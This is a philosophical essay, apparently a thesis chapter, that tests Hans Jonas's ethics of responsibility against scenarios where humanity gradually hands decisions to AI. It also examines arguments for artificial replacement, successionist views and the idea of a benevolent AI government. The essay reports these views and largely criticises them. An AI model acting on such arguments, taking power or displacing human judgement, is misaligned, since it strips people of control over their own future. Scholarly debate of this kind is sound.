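Jonas believed that values people merely choose can't bind them, because they could choose differently. He looked for value in nature instead, and began with purposes. A clock has a purpose only because a clockmaker gave it one. A court of law is also a human invention, but its judges want justice done, so they share its purpose. Animals have purposes that nobody gave them. A cat lies in wait to catch a mouse, and even the simplest organism has to keep taking in new matter to stay alive.

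According to the Center for Humans and Nature's *Life and the Ethics of Responsibility*, Jonas inferred from human experience that some kind of purpose exists throughout nature, because we know that we act for purposes and we evolved from simpler organisms. This inference is hasty, since evolution often produces abilities that earlier creatures lacked. The distant ancestors of birds, for example, couldn't fly at all. Theis also notes that Jonas wavered over whether purpose began with life or was already latent in matter. But his ethics only needs living things to have purposes, which is much easier to believe than that matter has them.

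If a being has a purpose, success is good and failure is bad relative to that purpose. Jonas went further and claimed that the capacity to have purposes is good in itself. Chernilo quotes him calling it "infinitely superior to any purposelessness of being". His main argument was that nobody can consistently deny this claim. For example, people who seek nirvana want to be free of all purposes, but they have made that freedom their purpose.

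This shows only that people who reject purposes have at least one, not that it is good to have any. Such a purpose is not paradoxical. Someone who takes a sleeping pill, for example, wants to have no purposes for eight hours. Jonas seems to have noticed the weakness. Theis cites a footnote in which Jonas concedes that his reasoning is partly ad hominem, because it exploits our spontaneous preference for one of two logically possible alternatives.

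A more famous objection is that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be. David Hume made this point in the eighteenth century, and G. E. Moore attacked a related mistake, the naturalistic fallacy, in 1903. Jonas replied that the ban on deriving an "ought" from an "is" presupposes that nature contains no value. If nature does contain value, a complete description of it will include some facts about what ought to be. He added that the belief in a value-free nature is itself metaphysical, and that no experiment has confirmed it.

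This reply partly succeeds, because physicists leave value out of their descriptions as a matter of method, and their success doesn't prove that value doesn't exist. But Jonas still has to show that what matters to an organism ought to matter to us. A tapeworm strives to stay alive, yet a doctor removes it with a clear conscience. Perhaps the doctor ought to feel slight regret, but we can't learn that from the biology of tapeworms.

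Tiarsmith thinks Jonas's argument fails for a different reason. The capacity to choose purposes makes evil actions possible as well as good ones, so he doubts that it can be good in itself and suggests that it may be valuable only as a means to acting well. This seems too quick, because many philosophers count knowledge as good in itself even though it also makes some evil actions possible.

A better objection is that Jonas's argument would prove too much. If the capacity for purposes gives a thing a claim to exist, every living thing has that claim. Jonas accepted much of this and wrote that people must stop killing the great whales even if stopping hurts human interests in the short term. He put human beings first because only they can choose their purposes freely and take responsibility for other creatures.

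The philosopher Paul Ricoeur thought that a philosophy of biology could show at most that life tends to continue, and he doubted that this could support Jonas's demand that future people be human in a fuller sense. Franzini Tibaldeo and Frogneux, who report this objection, answer that Jonas never reduced life to self-preservation, since he thought that organisms stay alive only by continually changing and reaching beyond their present state. Their answer corrects a misreading, but they leave open whether Jonas's account of life is enough to ground an ethics.

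### What a newborn shows

Jonas's most persuasive example is a newborn baby. He says its mere breathing puts the people around it under a duty to care for it, and he adds, "Look and you know." The baby has a purpose of its own, since it is alive, and it will die unless someone helps. Its parents have no contract with it and can expect nothing in return. According to Theis, Jonas considered the example the best refutation of the view that no "ought" follows from an "is", because anyone who sees the baby seems to see the duty as well.

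The example also shows how the thought that something ought to exist becomes a duty for people who have the power to act on it. Tiarsmith makes the same point about extinction. Nobody would have failed in a duty if a comet destroyed humanity without warning, but if astronomers predicted the impact a hundred years ahead, people would have a duty to try to prevent it.

Toya objects that some people might look at a newborn and feel no responsibility. He argues that even one such person would show that the intuition isn't universal. Jonas's theory of nature would then be one among several that no one would have to adopt, and the duty to future generations would be relative.

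This sets too high a standard for an intuition. A person who feels nothing for a screaming baby may be missing something that is there, as a colour-blind person can miss the difference between a red and a green light. But Toya is right that the example doesn't compel anyone to accept Jonas's metaphysics. Feinberg could say that the baby has a right to food because it has an interest in it, and a utilitarian could point to its suffering. Neither reason for feeding the baby depends on a theory about purposes in nature.

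A more serious limitation of the example is that the baby already exists. Jonas says that a child has no right to exist before it does, so the example can't show that anyone ought to have another child. He tried to close this gap by saying that humanity begins anew with each child, so responsibility for a child is partly responsibility for humanity's continuation. But parents can do everything for their daughter without caring whether she ever has children. Even the last child born in variant B, where people choose to have no more children, could have had excellent parents.

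### The night nurse

Jonas's conclusion therefore depends on the claim that responsibility must not disappear from the world. In a later lecture, he made this claim almost his whole argument. As Toya reconstructs it, anyone capable of responsibility has, for that very reason, a duty to make sure that others will be capable of it in the future.

Responsibility for something can include a duty to ensure that someone takes over, but only while it still needs care. A night nurse may not go home until the day nurse arrives, because her patients need somebody responsible for them. People who store nuclear waste ought to ensure that someone can take over from them. But the night nurse may leave once the last patient has gone home. Her duty to her patients doesn't require that there always be nurses, let alone patients. Jonas could answer that living nature will always need care, but on his own account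 people became responsible for the biosphere because they gained the power to damage it. If there were no people, nature would no longer need protection from them.

Jonas needs the stronger claim that the disappearance of responsibility would be bad even if nothing were left that needed it. In the late lecture, he said that we recognise intuitively that responsibility is a value surpassing everything that came before it. He admitted, as Tiarsmith notes, that this isn't a proof.

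Toya also accuses Jonas of a "dogmatic humanism". Jonas says that only human beings can set their own interests aside to answer another creature's need, but he doesn't explain why no other living thing could. His argument depends on this claim, because responsibility could outlast humanity if some other kind of being, whether evolved or built by people, could take it on.

### Apel's appeal to argument

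Karl-Otto Apel, who developed discourse ethics alongside Jürgen Habermas, shared Jonas's concern for the future but not his method. Böhler's *Hans Jonas und die Aufhebung der klassischen Philosophie* (2015) calls Apel a rational post-Kantian and Jonas a metaphysical post-Aristotelian. Apel responded to Jonas's book in *The problem of a macroethic of responsibility to the future* (1987).

Apel's own ethics starts from what people assume when they argue. Anyone who argues seriously, even for the view that there are no duties, assumes that claims need reasons and that everyone else capable of arguing may examine those reasons as an equal. A sceptic can't argue against these assumptions without relying on them. Apel inferred that people must work towards an ideal community in which only the better argument counts. They can do this only within the actual community of human speakers, so he concluded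 that they must also ensure humanity's survival.

In *Ethik der Verantwortung*, Burckhart (2012) describes Apel's approach as universally reciprocal, because it takes account of the interests of everyone who takes part in life. Toya sees this as a disadvantage, because Apel has to treat people of the distant future as though we stood in a mutual relationship with them, whereas Jonas can admit that we will never meet or talk to them.

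Apel's starting point is more secure than Jonas's, since even a sceptic has to accept some rules of argument, but the duty to preserve humanity doesn't follow from it. A mathematician who publishes a proof implies that any competent reader could check it, but not that there must always be competent readers. Suppose everyone alive discussed whether to have more children and freely agreed not to. They could follow every rule of fair argument, and they would have excluded no one who ever existed. Apel could reply that they had abandoned the pursuit of an ideal community, but that would be an objection only if people had to pursue this goal for ever, which the rules of argument don't require.

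### Must morality preserve itself?

Tiarsmith distinguishes three versions of Jonas's argument and concludes that all of them fail. In the earliest, from an essay on economics, Jonas says that people have an economy because they have bodies to feed and children to provide for, and infers that economic activity must not destroy the possibility of future economic life. Tiarsmith replies that if twenty other male sailors had washed ashore with Robinson Crusoe, they could have divided up the island and traded, although none of them would have had children there. Providing for children is therefore not essential to an economy. He thinks the 1979 version fails because Jonas doesn't show that the capacity for purposes is good in itself, and the late version fails because Jonas appeals to an intuition and has no answer to someone who doesn't share it.

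He nevertheless thinks that he can save the conclusion without a theory of nature. His main opponent is Narveson, who argued in 1967 that there is no moral reason for humanity to continue. Narveson pointed out that we ought to keep our promises but don't have to make as many promises as possible. In the same way, we have duties to the people who exist, but we needn't create people in order to have duties to them. Whether there will be human beings in the future is then a matter of preference. Tiarsmith objects that nobody can consistently regard morality as binding and its survival as a matter of taste. His argument runs roughly as follows:

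1. At least one moral principle is objectively binding.
2. A binding principle must be valid in the future as well as now.
3. Nobody can act on a moral principle unless there are beings who can freely choose their ends.
4. A binding principle therefore requires us to preserve such beings and the conditions they need.
5. Human beings can freely choose their ends, so we must ensure that humanity continues.

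Tiarsmith replaces Jonas's four wordings with the instruction to act so that the effects are "compatible with the permanence of ethics". He admits that he merely assumes the first premise and that his argument won't persuade a nihilist. This limit is reasonable, since it would still be remarkable if everyone who accepted any morality at all had to accept a duty to preserve humanity.

The argument fails at the fourth step, however, because a principle can be valid when there is nobody to follow it. The rule against torture would hold in an empty world in the sense that it would bind anyone who appeared there, and nobody would be breaking it in the meantime. The duty to keep promises is also valid on a day when nobody has made any. Narveson can therefore believe that morality binds every person who will ever live and still have no view about whether there should be more people.

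Tiarsmith further claims that if moral conduct is good in itself, every instance of it is objectively valuable and ought to be preserved. This claim would close the gap, and it means he doesn't have to show that human beings are unique. If rational beings lived on another planet, people would have a duty not to destroy the conditions for moral conduct there, and they would have the same duty towards humanity.

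But Tiarsmith's claim has the same form as the one he found unsupported in Jonas. Jonas infers that the capacity for purposes must continue to exist because it is good in itself, and Tiarsmith infers the same about moral conduct. The inference isn't obviously sound for moral conduct, much of which is valuable because somebody needs it. We admire a firefighter who carries a child out of a burning house, but we would prefer that there had been no fire, and we don't regret a year without rescues. Tiarsmith's repair of Jonas's argument therefore fails unless we already believe that a world without moral beings would lack something that ought to exist.

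Someone who accepts Jonas's axiom can condemn a peaceful end of humanity that has no victims. The claim that every moral objection needs a victim is also an unproven axiom. Jonas's is harder to accept, because almost everyone agrees that it matters when a person is harmed or wronged, whereas Narveson and many others see nothing wrong with a world without people. Jonas had no argument that would oblige them to change their minds.

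## Whether Jonas's principle condemns gradual disempowerment

Even if Jonas was right that people have an unconditional duty to preserve humanity, it isn't obvious which versions of the handover would violate that duty. His main examples were pollution, genetic engineering and the control of behaviour with drugs, not societies that leave their decisions to machines. But he described a similar process in his 1972 lecture, and in his later book he wrote that we must never gamble with "the existence or the essence of man as a whole" (quoted in Dinneen 2014, *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*).

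### Existence and essence

The childless ending in variant B violates the duty to preserve humanity's existence, even though everyone agrees to it. Jonas says in the book that this duty includes a duty to have children, though not necessarily for every individual. A couple may therefore remain childless, provided that their whole generation does not. This leaves open who should have children if nobody wants to.

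The 1972 lecture suggests another reason to regret an end to births. Jonas imagined that biologists could abolish ageing. Births would have to fall along with deaths, so a world without death would have no young people. He thought it would lose the wonder of people who see everything for the first time, which no amount of experience can replace. He posed this as a question, but the concern applies to variant B, whose last inhabitants would spend decades without meeting anyone young.

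In variant C, humanity survives but loses its essence because people's judgement has withered. Jonas wanted the future world to contain "a mankind worthy of the human name". In the book he says that future people will have a duty to be truly human, and he feared that technology could take away their ability to recognise that duty.

The people in variant C are content, but Jonas wouldn't accept their contentment as a defence. *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, cites his remark that descendants' failure to complain about their lost dignity would be the "gravest accusation" against the people who had made them that way. We normally identify victims by asking who could complain, but Jonas thought that people could do wrong by leaving nobody able to complain.

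This half of his principle is easy to overlook. *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment* (2023) cites Jonas in support of values it considers necessary for humankind to exist, and summarizes his imperative as saying that humankind must exist. An AI system that followed only this summary could maintain variant C for a million years.

Variant A, where people live in comfort without influence, is the hardest case. On Toya's reading, the idea of Man is the idea of a being capable of responsibility, and the people in variant A still fit it. But Jonas thought that people are responsible for what lies in their power, and these people have very little power. Of his two models of responsibility, the parent who cares for a child and the statesman who cares for a community, only the parent remains in variant A. According to the Center for Humans and Nature essay, Jonas requires that the human being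 remain capable of "freely taking care of himself and the world". People in variant A can look after themselves and one another, but they can't take care of the world.

Jonas's principle therefore condemns variants B and C clearly and variant A only on a demanding reading of what is essential to human beings.

### The human way of dealing with human problems

An argument in the 1972 lecture may count more directly against variant A. Jonas asked whether we should give schoolchildren drugs to make them want to learn, calm aggressive people with electrodes in the brain, or stimulate the brain to produce contentment when there is nothing to be content about. He assumed the aims were good and set side effects aside. He objected that every such technique bypasses "the human way of dealing with human problems" and diminishes people's dignity, "regardless of the question of compulsion or consent".

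A teacher with a bored class can explain why the lesson matters or make it more interesting, and the pupils can respond or refuse. A drug could make them pay attention without anyone persuading them. The handover mostly leaves people's brains alone, but it can bypass people in a similar way. Two neighbours who disagree about a fence could argue and compromise, or they could let an AI system work out a settlement both will accept. The fence might end up in the same place, and both might be glad to avoid the argument, but if they used the AI, neither would have had to listen to the other or give way.

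Public institutions would change too. If machines with no purposes of their own replaced all the judges, a court would become more like Jonas's clock, which has only its maker's purpose. Its verdicts might be fairer, but the machines deciding its cases would not care about justice.

This argument could easily condemn harmless changes too. Drivers at a busy junction once had to wave one another through, and traffic lights replaced this with an impersonal mechanism without harming anyone's dignity. Jonas did not object to relieving the distressing symptoms of mental patients, and he admitted that the lines are not easy to draw. He said the decisive question was what kind of individuals make up a society. Traffic lights barely change drivers, but people who let machines settle every disagreement for four generations might forget how to settle one.

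Jonas also explained why people would find it hard to stop. Successful technology rewards the abilities that produced it and depends on them for its upkeep, so those abilities grow at the expense of others. "If nothing succeeds like success," he wrote, "nothing also entraps like success." He expected people to become increasingly absorbed in making things, whereas in the handover machines take over the making too. The trap is still similar, because each good decision by a machine makes it more tempting to delegate the next one.

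Jonas also warned that a cumulative process may use up the conditions it depends on. Variant C fits this warning because its handover relies on people's consent while wearing away the judgement that makes their consent count.

### How much loss is too much?

Jonas's principle is difficult to apply to less extreme cases because he never says exactly what makes a human life genuine. Berdinesen (2023), in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, explains genuine human life in terms of autonomy, dignity, integrity and vulnerability. This list doesn't settle whether life in variant A is genuine, since people there have autonomy in private life but not in public life.

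Becchi and Franzini Tibaldeo, who draw on Jonas to criticise transhumanism, argue that transhumanists such as Nick Bostrom and Ray Kurzweil seem to reject vulnerability as a basic feature of human beings. If vulnerability is a basic feature, machines that protected people from every danger would take away something human. But the vaccine that wiped out smallpox also made people less vulnerable, and hardly anyone regrets it, so we would still need to know how much vulnerability a genuine human life requires.

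de Oliveira (2025), in *Technology as a Threat to the Image of Human Being*, finds the same gap in projects to perfect human beings, since their supporters have no image of the human being to use as a standard. Jonas's critics could say that he has no agreed image to defend either. His answer was that we discover what we value by noticing what we recoil from. According to Dinneen, he thought that Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* could help people in this way. Readers recoil from Huxley's drugged and contented citizens, and so learn that they care about more than contentment.

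Our reactions are a useful warning but a poor way to draw a boundary. Many people recoiled from the first heart transplants and got used to them within a few years. The first generation of the handover might be horrified by variant A and the fourth might see nothing wrong with it, and it isn't obvious which generation we should trust.

The principle can still be useful without an exact boundary, just as the word "bald" is, but Jonas gives us no way to judge the cases in between.

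### Habermas and the ethics of the species

Jürgen Habermas tried, without relying on a theory of purposes in nature, to explain what people could lose. In *The Future of Human Nature* (German 2001, English 2003), he considers parents who choose their child's genes to improve the child rather than to prevent a serious disease. A teenager whose parents made her practise the violin can argue with them, give it up or decide that they were right. She can't respond to a genetic design in the same way. Habermas worries that she might not see herself as the sole author of her life, or as the equal of the people who designed her.

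He doesn't think an early embryo has the rights of a person, and the child's life may go very well. He fears damage to the way people understand themselves as a species, as free and equal beings who answer for their own lives. He calls concern for this self-understanding an "ethics of the species", and he thinks morality depends on it. Like Jonas, he therefore identifies a wrong that goes beyond injury to an individual.

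His argument fits the handover in one respect, because the fourth generation can't argue with the people who signed the contracts or undo what they did. Habermas quotes Jonas's warning that our power over our descendants will leave the living in bondage to the dead.

In other respects the handover is less troubling than genetic design. Nobody has planned the character of the people in variant A, and they can still regard one another as equals and live their private lives as they choose. They can no longer make their own laws together, which matters a great deal in Habermas's political theory, but their moral self-understanding is largely intact. In variant C people no longer understand themselves as responsible at all, so his argument applies in full.

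Michael Sandel objected to arguments of this kind that a child whose genes nobody designed isn't free to choose her characteristics either. Habermas can reply that it matters whether chance or another person decides them. The handover raises a similar question. Every generation inherits a world that other people have shaped, but people in variant A can't reshape theirs.

Habermas offers little against variant B. His ethics protects relations among people who exist, and doesn't imply that there must always be people. He admits he can't prove that we ought to want a moral form of life, and appeals to an understanding of ourselves that we already share. This makes his view easier to accept than Jonas's metaphysics. But it has less force against people who have lost that understanding, whereas Jonas thought the idea of Man would bind us even if nobody believed in it any more.

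### Must humanity continue if people are unhappy?

Jonas demands that humanity go on despite persistent unhappiness, and even despite a persistent surplus "of immorality over morality". He would therefore choose a miserable humanity over the cheerful one in variant C if the miserable one could still take responsibility.

This is partly sensible, because if the duty to continue depended on happiness, any generation with a gloomy forecast could decide to be the last. Europeans during the Black Death had good reason to expect misery, and we can be glad they didn't stop having children. Their example gives us reason to distrust forecasts, but it doesn't show that people should continue when the misery is certain and permanent. Parents who had children knowing that those children would find life unbearable would be making them suffer for the sake of an idea. This fits badly with Jonas's own example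 of the newborn baby, which needs care for its own sake.

A more moderate version of the principle would apply only while people's lives are worth living. Welfare would then determine whether the duty exists, but it wouldn't rank the futures that satisfy it. Every life in both histories of the test case is worth living, so this version would still favour retained control over variant C, even though C has nine more points of felt welfare. This version needs a line between lives worth living and other lives, so Fanciullo's objection to such lines would apply here too.

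### What a firm or a citizen has to do

Jonas addressed his imperative to public policy. In the lecture he says "it is the aggregate, not the individual doer or deed that matters". If 100 firms each remove one per cent of consequential decisions from human control, a government ought to stop them before the total grows too large, but Jonas gives no reason to single out any one firm.

He still gives individuals some responsibility. He says that an act is responsible only if the person who performs it considers its cumulative effects, and that ignorance is no longer an excuse. A manager who signs a contract with an AI company may not be able to change the cumulative effect, but she ought to find out what will happen if every firm does the same. If the answer worries her, she can press for a rule that applies to all firms, much as Iris Marion Young recommended to people who buy clothes made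 in sweatshops.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) applies this duty of knowledge to AI. It quotes Jonas's statement that our knowledge must match the scale of our actions, and concludes that we have duties to foresee a technology's effects and respond to what we find. These duties are especially demanding for a company whose product advises hundreds of millions of people. The company's decisions about how that product behaves are legally private, but their effects are as large as those of many public policies.

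Good intentions may not be enough to discover those effects. *The crisis of individual responsibility in technological societies* argues that the behaviour of complex systems challenges Jonas's notion of responsibility, because we can't assume our surroundings will respond in a simple, predictable way. Jonas accepted that prediction would always lag behind technical power, and concluded that people should admit their ignorance and hold back.

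People may also stop regarding a decision as theirs. Wojewoda (2025) applies the ideas of Jonas and the philosopher Andrew Feenberg to moral responsibility and intelligent machines. The paper uses the term "adiaphorization", which the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman coined for the way organisations make actions seem morally neutral. An official who rejects a housing application on a machine's advice may think she has nothing to justify. If every official thinks this, people can lose the habit of responsibility long before they lose the legal power to decide.

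### When the forecasts disagree

Jonas, in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, argues that we should give a bad prognosis more weight than a good one. His main reasons are that the possible losses are enormous while our ability to predict them is poor, and that technological processes gain a momentum that makes them hard to correct later. He expected people to complain when a predicted disaster failed to arrive, and replied that such predictions are meant to prevent the disaster, so its absence may mean the prediction worked.

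In the test case, this rule matters most to the first generation. They can't know whether their descendants will keep their judgement, as in variant A, or lose it, as in variant C. People often get worse at things they never practise, so the bad prognosis is quite plausible. So someone with no objection to variant A could still refuse to take a path that might end in variant C.

Jonas allowed some gambles. In an example that Tiarsmith discusses, a statesman may risk his nation's existence in a war to prevent a terrible evil. Most technology improves a life that is already tolerable rather than preventing such an evil, and Jonas thought no improvement could justify even a small risk to humanity. The handover of control clearly belongs with the improvements, since people who keep control are doing well and would continue to do better.

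Real choices may be less clear, because it can also be dangerous to refuse a technology. Tiarsmith points out that we are no more certain of the results of caution than of the results of boldness, and that people who gave up modern technology would lose the means to deflect an asteroid. Suppose a government has to choose between three policies, with these invented figures:

| Policy | Chance that humanity dies out | Felt welfare if it survives | Expected felt welfare |
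|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent handover | 1% | 75 | 74.25 |
| No advanced AI | 2% | 60 | 58.8 |
| AI under control that people can take back | 0.5% | 70 | 69.65 |

The last column multiplies welfare by the chance of survival and counts extinction as zero. By this measure the permanent handover is best. If we follow Jonas literally and accept no risk to humanity, we have to reject all three policies, which doesn't help a government that must choose one. A more reasonable reading is that we should make the risk as small as possible, in which case the government should choose the policy that uses AI but lets people take back control. If that policy weren't available, the same reading would favour the permanent handover over having no advanced AI, provided the handover left people's capacity for responsibility intact.

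Tiarsmith keeps a version of Jonas's rule. He accepts that new technology has repeatedly saved people from disasters that earlier writers predicted, but he thinks it would be reckless to rely on it doing so again. This is a good argument for refusing a gamble when a safer choice exists, but it doesn't show that doing without a technology is always safer.

Jonas may not have intended a complete theory of decisions under risk. Dinneen notes that Jonas admitted at the end of the book that he was one-sided, and defended this with Aristotle's advice to lean away from the fault one is more likely to commit. On this view, a society that is too hopeful about technology should listen to its pessimists, while a society paralysed by fear might need the opposite advice.

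### Rule by the wise

Jonas doubted that democracies could carry out his principle, because elected governments answer to people who are alive now and "the non-existent has no lobby". In the lecture he asked what force could represent the future, and called this an extreme form of the old question about the power of the wise.

His book goes further and considers whether an ecological crisis might require a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny", and whether leaders might have to use a noble lie, the useful public falsehood Plato describes in the *Republic*, to persuade people to consume less. Kerry Whiteside concluded that Jonas's reasoning leads to environmental authoritarianism. Marianna Gensabella Furnari called the noble lie a "self-contradictory solution", because rulers would use coercion to impose a responsibility that should come from freedom.

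Dinneen defends Jonas by reading these passages as warnings. If people see that their extravagance could make tyranny necessary, they may cut back while they still have a choice. Jonas also hoped the grim truth might inspire people without any lie. This reading is plausible, but it doesn't remove the problem, since Jonas said the solution should come about "freely if possible, compelled if necessary".

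The problem is worse when we apply his ethics to AI. A very capable and kindly AI government might be the best available example of a well-informed, well-intentioned tyranny. It could look much further ahead than any parliament and would not need to win the next election. If we cared only about humanity's existence, Jonas's argument for emergency rule could become an argument for handing power to AI.

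Jonas's concern for humanity's essence rules out this conclusion in most cases. A government that made every important decision for people would endanger the capacity it was supposed to protect. He could consistently allow at most a temporary emergency government that people could later remove, and the test case contains no emergency.

### Could machines meet the duty?

In variant B, the AI systems remain after the last person dies. If they could be responsible for the world, responsibility would outlast humanity, and Jonas would have one less reason to object. The duty he describes, to ensure that responsibility has future bearers, requires people to exist only if those bearers must be human.

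Ngono (2024) calls responsibility in Jonas's sense the Rubicon that AI could not cross, and concludes that the success of AI increases human responsibility. This agrees with Jonas's view that an organism's existence matters to the organism itself because it is a "continuous achievement" (quoted in Chernilo). A computer, by contrast, can be switched off overnight and be the same machine in the morning. On this view, nothing is at stake for the computer, so it has no good of its own that anyone ought to protect.

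This may show that we have no duties to machines, but it doesn't show that machines can't have duties. A being with no needs of its own might still be able to recognise what others need and act on it. People who believe in angels think they neither eat nor die, but don't conclude that angels can't have duties. To exclude machines, Jonas would have to argue that only a vulnerable being can understand what a vulnerable being needs. That might be true, but he can't establish it just by describing how organisms live.

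Even if there were responsible machines, we might still have a duty to preserve humanity. If Tiarsmith is right that every instance of moral conduct ought to continue, we ought to preserve both the machines and human beings.

Moreta Reyes (2025), in *La última frontera de la filosofía*, combines Jonas with Parfit and Bostrom and asks whether we should try to preserve *Homo sapiens* or consciousness in any material. Jonas writes of "human life" and "humanity on earth", but his argument from responsibility doesn't explain why the species matters. Some advocates of replacement would welcome machines as our successors for this reason.

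Jonas can give a better answer with his rule about bad prognoses than with his biology. We may never be certain that machines are responsible rather than merely behaving as if they were. If humanity ended and the machines were mere mechanisms, nobody would be left to discover the mistake. Anyone who accepts the rule should therefore refuse to let machines replace humanity while this doubt remains. If the doubt ever disappeared, Jonas would need another reason to insist that the future bearers of responsibility be human.

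## The case that a peaceful handover is acceptable

One can reject the first of the three claims and hold that nothing is wrong with the test case. Most critics instead start from the belief that something is wrong and try to say what. Philosophers who argue that nothing is wrong have mostly written about extinction, so their arguments apply best to variant B, where people choose to have no more children. Some people in the AI industry go further and would welcome machines as our successors.

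### Does it matter when humanity ends?

Our species will end some day whatever we do, because the stars will burn out. Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, doubts that it matters, from an impersonal standpoint, when this happens. A woman who dies at twenty dies too young because human lives have a usual length and a familiar shape, but the history of humanity has neither. Our own time will seem to have been "the childhood of our species" (Lenman's phrase, quoted in Handfield's *A good exit*) if there are people for countless millennia to come, and its old age if everyone disappears tomorrow. Neither would be a tragedy in itself unless history had a goal that it would be tragic to miss, and Lenman thinks very few of us believe it has one.

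Lenman doesn't conclude that people should be indifferent to imminent extinction. He compares our dismay at the prospect to that of people who planned to have children and find that they can't. A generation that learns it will be the last loses the successors who would have carried on its work. This loss is real, but some generation has to suffer it.

The argument is strongest if the number of good lives is the same whenever the end comes. Usually a later end means more good lives, and a total utilitarian will think this matters a great deal. Knutzen's example of unfinished science also suggests that a project can have a goal even if history as a whole has none.

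### Reasons that belong to the last generations

Handfield turns Lenman's point into a simple model. The well-being of generation *i* in a history of *n* generations is

*wᵢ*(*n*) = *pᵢ* + *sᵢ*(*n*)

where *p* stands for goods that a generation produces and enjoys itself, and *s* for goods that it gets when later generations continue its projects.

Suppose each generation has 60 points of its own and gets 10 more if another generation follows. In a history of three generations, the scores are 70, 70 and 60. If the third generation has children, it gains 10 points, and the scores are 70, 70, 70 and 60. The fourth generation misses out on the extra 10, but it can't say it would have been better off in the shorter history, where it wouldn't have existed. Every generation therefore has a reason to want successors. But exactly one generation goes without the extra points in either history, and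 postponing the end only changes which one. Handfield calls such reasons partial, because they depend on a generation's relationship to its own successors, though he grants that any benevolent observer would also wish that generation's projects well.

Handfield looks for impartial reasons to prolong the species and finds few that don't reduce to individual welfare. He imagines two histories with the same number of equally good lives. One has a population the size of New York's for a short period, and the other has a population the size of Swindon's for a much longer one. Frick thought the longer kind of history clearly better, but Handfield thinks neither is better. He also imagines that a meteorite will destroy humanity, and that giving one more person a hard kick in the shins would let the paintings in the Uffizi Gallery outlast us for a while. He can't believe that this would be worth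 the kick. I agree about the paintings, but nobody would be there to see them, whereas a surviving humanity would include people who care about being part of it.

Impartial reasons may even come to favour extinction. The Earth will become too hot to live on long before the Sun swells and engulfs it in about five billion years, and people who escape to other stars will face the same problem later. A generation might then gain 10 points by having children whose lives were so bad that it would be better if they had never lived. Handfield expects people in that position to deceive themselves, and thinks they may need great moral courage to stop having children. This doesn't make him an antinatalist in the sense described in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (Roberts 2025), which is someone who thinks human extinction would be better than long survival.

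Variant B seems to remove the partial reasons, because its last generation doesn't want successors and the AI systems could continue any projects it cares about. Handfield says that what matters is cultural continuity with our successors, who needn't be human. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher similarly argues that artificial beings could give us the collective afterlife Scheffler thought we needed, in which human-like lives continue after our own deaths.

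However, Handfield's argument doesn't show that variant B is acceptable. He assumes that it is better for people with sufficiently good lives to exist than not. A fifth generation at 68 points under retained control would presumably qualify, so his assumption gives an impartial reason against variant B. To avoid this, a defender of variant B has to say that extra happy people make the world neither better nor worse. Handfield takes this view seriously but sets it aside for the sake of argument, and it still faces Broome's objection that such neutrality is "greedy".

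### Should we make way for something better?

Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that we should positively aim at human extinction once we can create artificial creatures who would live much better lives. His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, creativity and the capacity for love.
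2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human defects such as ageing, cruelty and unreasonable desires.
3. Land, energy and raw materials are limited, and they would support better lives if they went to these creatures instead of to human beings.
4. Humanity could die out without much cost to anyone alive.
5. If a fairly small sacrifice on our part would make life much better for later generations, we should make it, even if this changes who will exist.
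6. We should therefore bring about our own extinction and leave the resources to them.

Shiller assumes the first two premises. He defends the fifth, which is the main moral premise, by comparing it with a principle that few people reject. Most of us think it would be wrong to heat the planet for our own gain, even if the people who suffered from the heat owed their existence to our decision. Our decision wouldn't have lowered their well-being, because they would otherwise never have lived, so our objection must be that we chose worse lives over better ones. We would make the same choice if we went on having human children when we could create happier artificial ones. Shiller adds that nearly every large policy has both good and bad effects on the distant future, so if only the bad effects counted, almost no large policy would be acceptable.

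Shiller makes clever use of the non-identity problem. Parfit's readers condemn resource depletion by comparing the lives of the different people who would exist under each policy. Once they allow that comparison, Shiller can use it to argue for replacing humans.

His proposal is gentler than it sounds. He rules out force and suicide, and suggests that each generation might be much smaller than the one before. The last people needn't be lonely, because their artificial offspring would keep them company. He says it would be "the good and decent thing" for humanity to disappear, but he doesn't say that it has a strict obligation to, or that anyone who wants a child should go without one. His proposal is very similar to variant B, except that in variant B people stop having children simply because they don't want them.

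Some readers will object that struggle and imperfection give human lives depth. Shiller replies that we could design artificial creatures with whatever imperfections were good for them, and that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if humans already had the ideal amount of misery. He thinks curing human defects would be harder than building creatures without them, and that even perfected humans would need a lot of farmland. If we value diversity, he says, artificial creatures could be more varied than we are, and a few small human communities could remain.

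I think the fifth premise is more questionable than it looks. Imagine two islands where everyone is content, but the people on the first are much happier than those on the second and need half as much land. If the second people could die out comfortably and leave their island to the first, Shiller's principle implies that they should. Most of us would think they may keep their island and have children. We can believe this and still think it wrong to ruin the climate for our grandchildren, because people may have a special claim to continue their own way of life, but no such claim to luxuries that harm others. Shiller could answer that giving up this way of life is just another loss, which large enough benefits would outweigh. That may be right, but then our extinction would involve a loss to us beyond the discomfort of the last generation.

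Shiller says that his paper can be read as a reason to doubt its assumptions. He names three possible grounds for rejecting his argument: artificial minds may be impossible or impossible to recognise, human beings may have some value that nothing could replace, or we may owe very little to future generations. The third is an awkward ground for a critic of the handover, since anyone who accepts it has little reason to object to variant B.

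### Advocates of a successor

People who hope that AI will replace humanity are now called "successionists". Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium in New York in September 2025 on the "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. Its organiser, Dan Faggella, told the audience that consciousness might be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, that humanity carries it as a torch carries a flame, and that there might be a better torch. He contrasted "cosmic questions" with tying our moral aspirations "eternally to 23 chromosomes". A researcher from a large AI company told the reporter that he didn't mind if humans died out, because AI systems had learned from human writing and so the human spirit would live on.

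Guillaume Verdon, who founded the effective accelerationism movement, appeals to the universe's supposed drive towards greater intelligence, and has written that his movement "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". This is a much weaker argument than Shiller's or Faggella's, because the fact that the universe tends towards something, such as the burning out of every star, doesn't mean we ought to help it happen.

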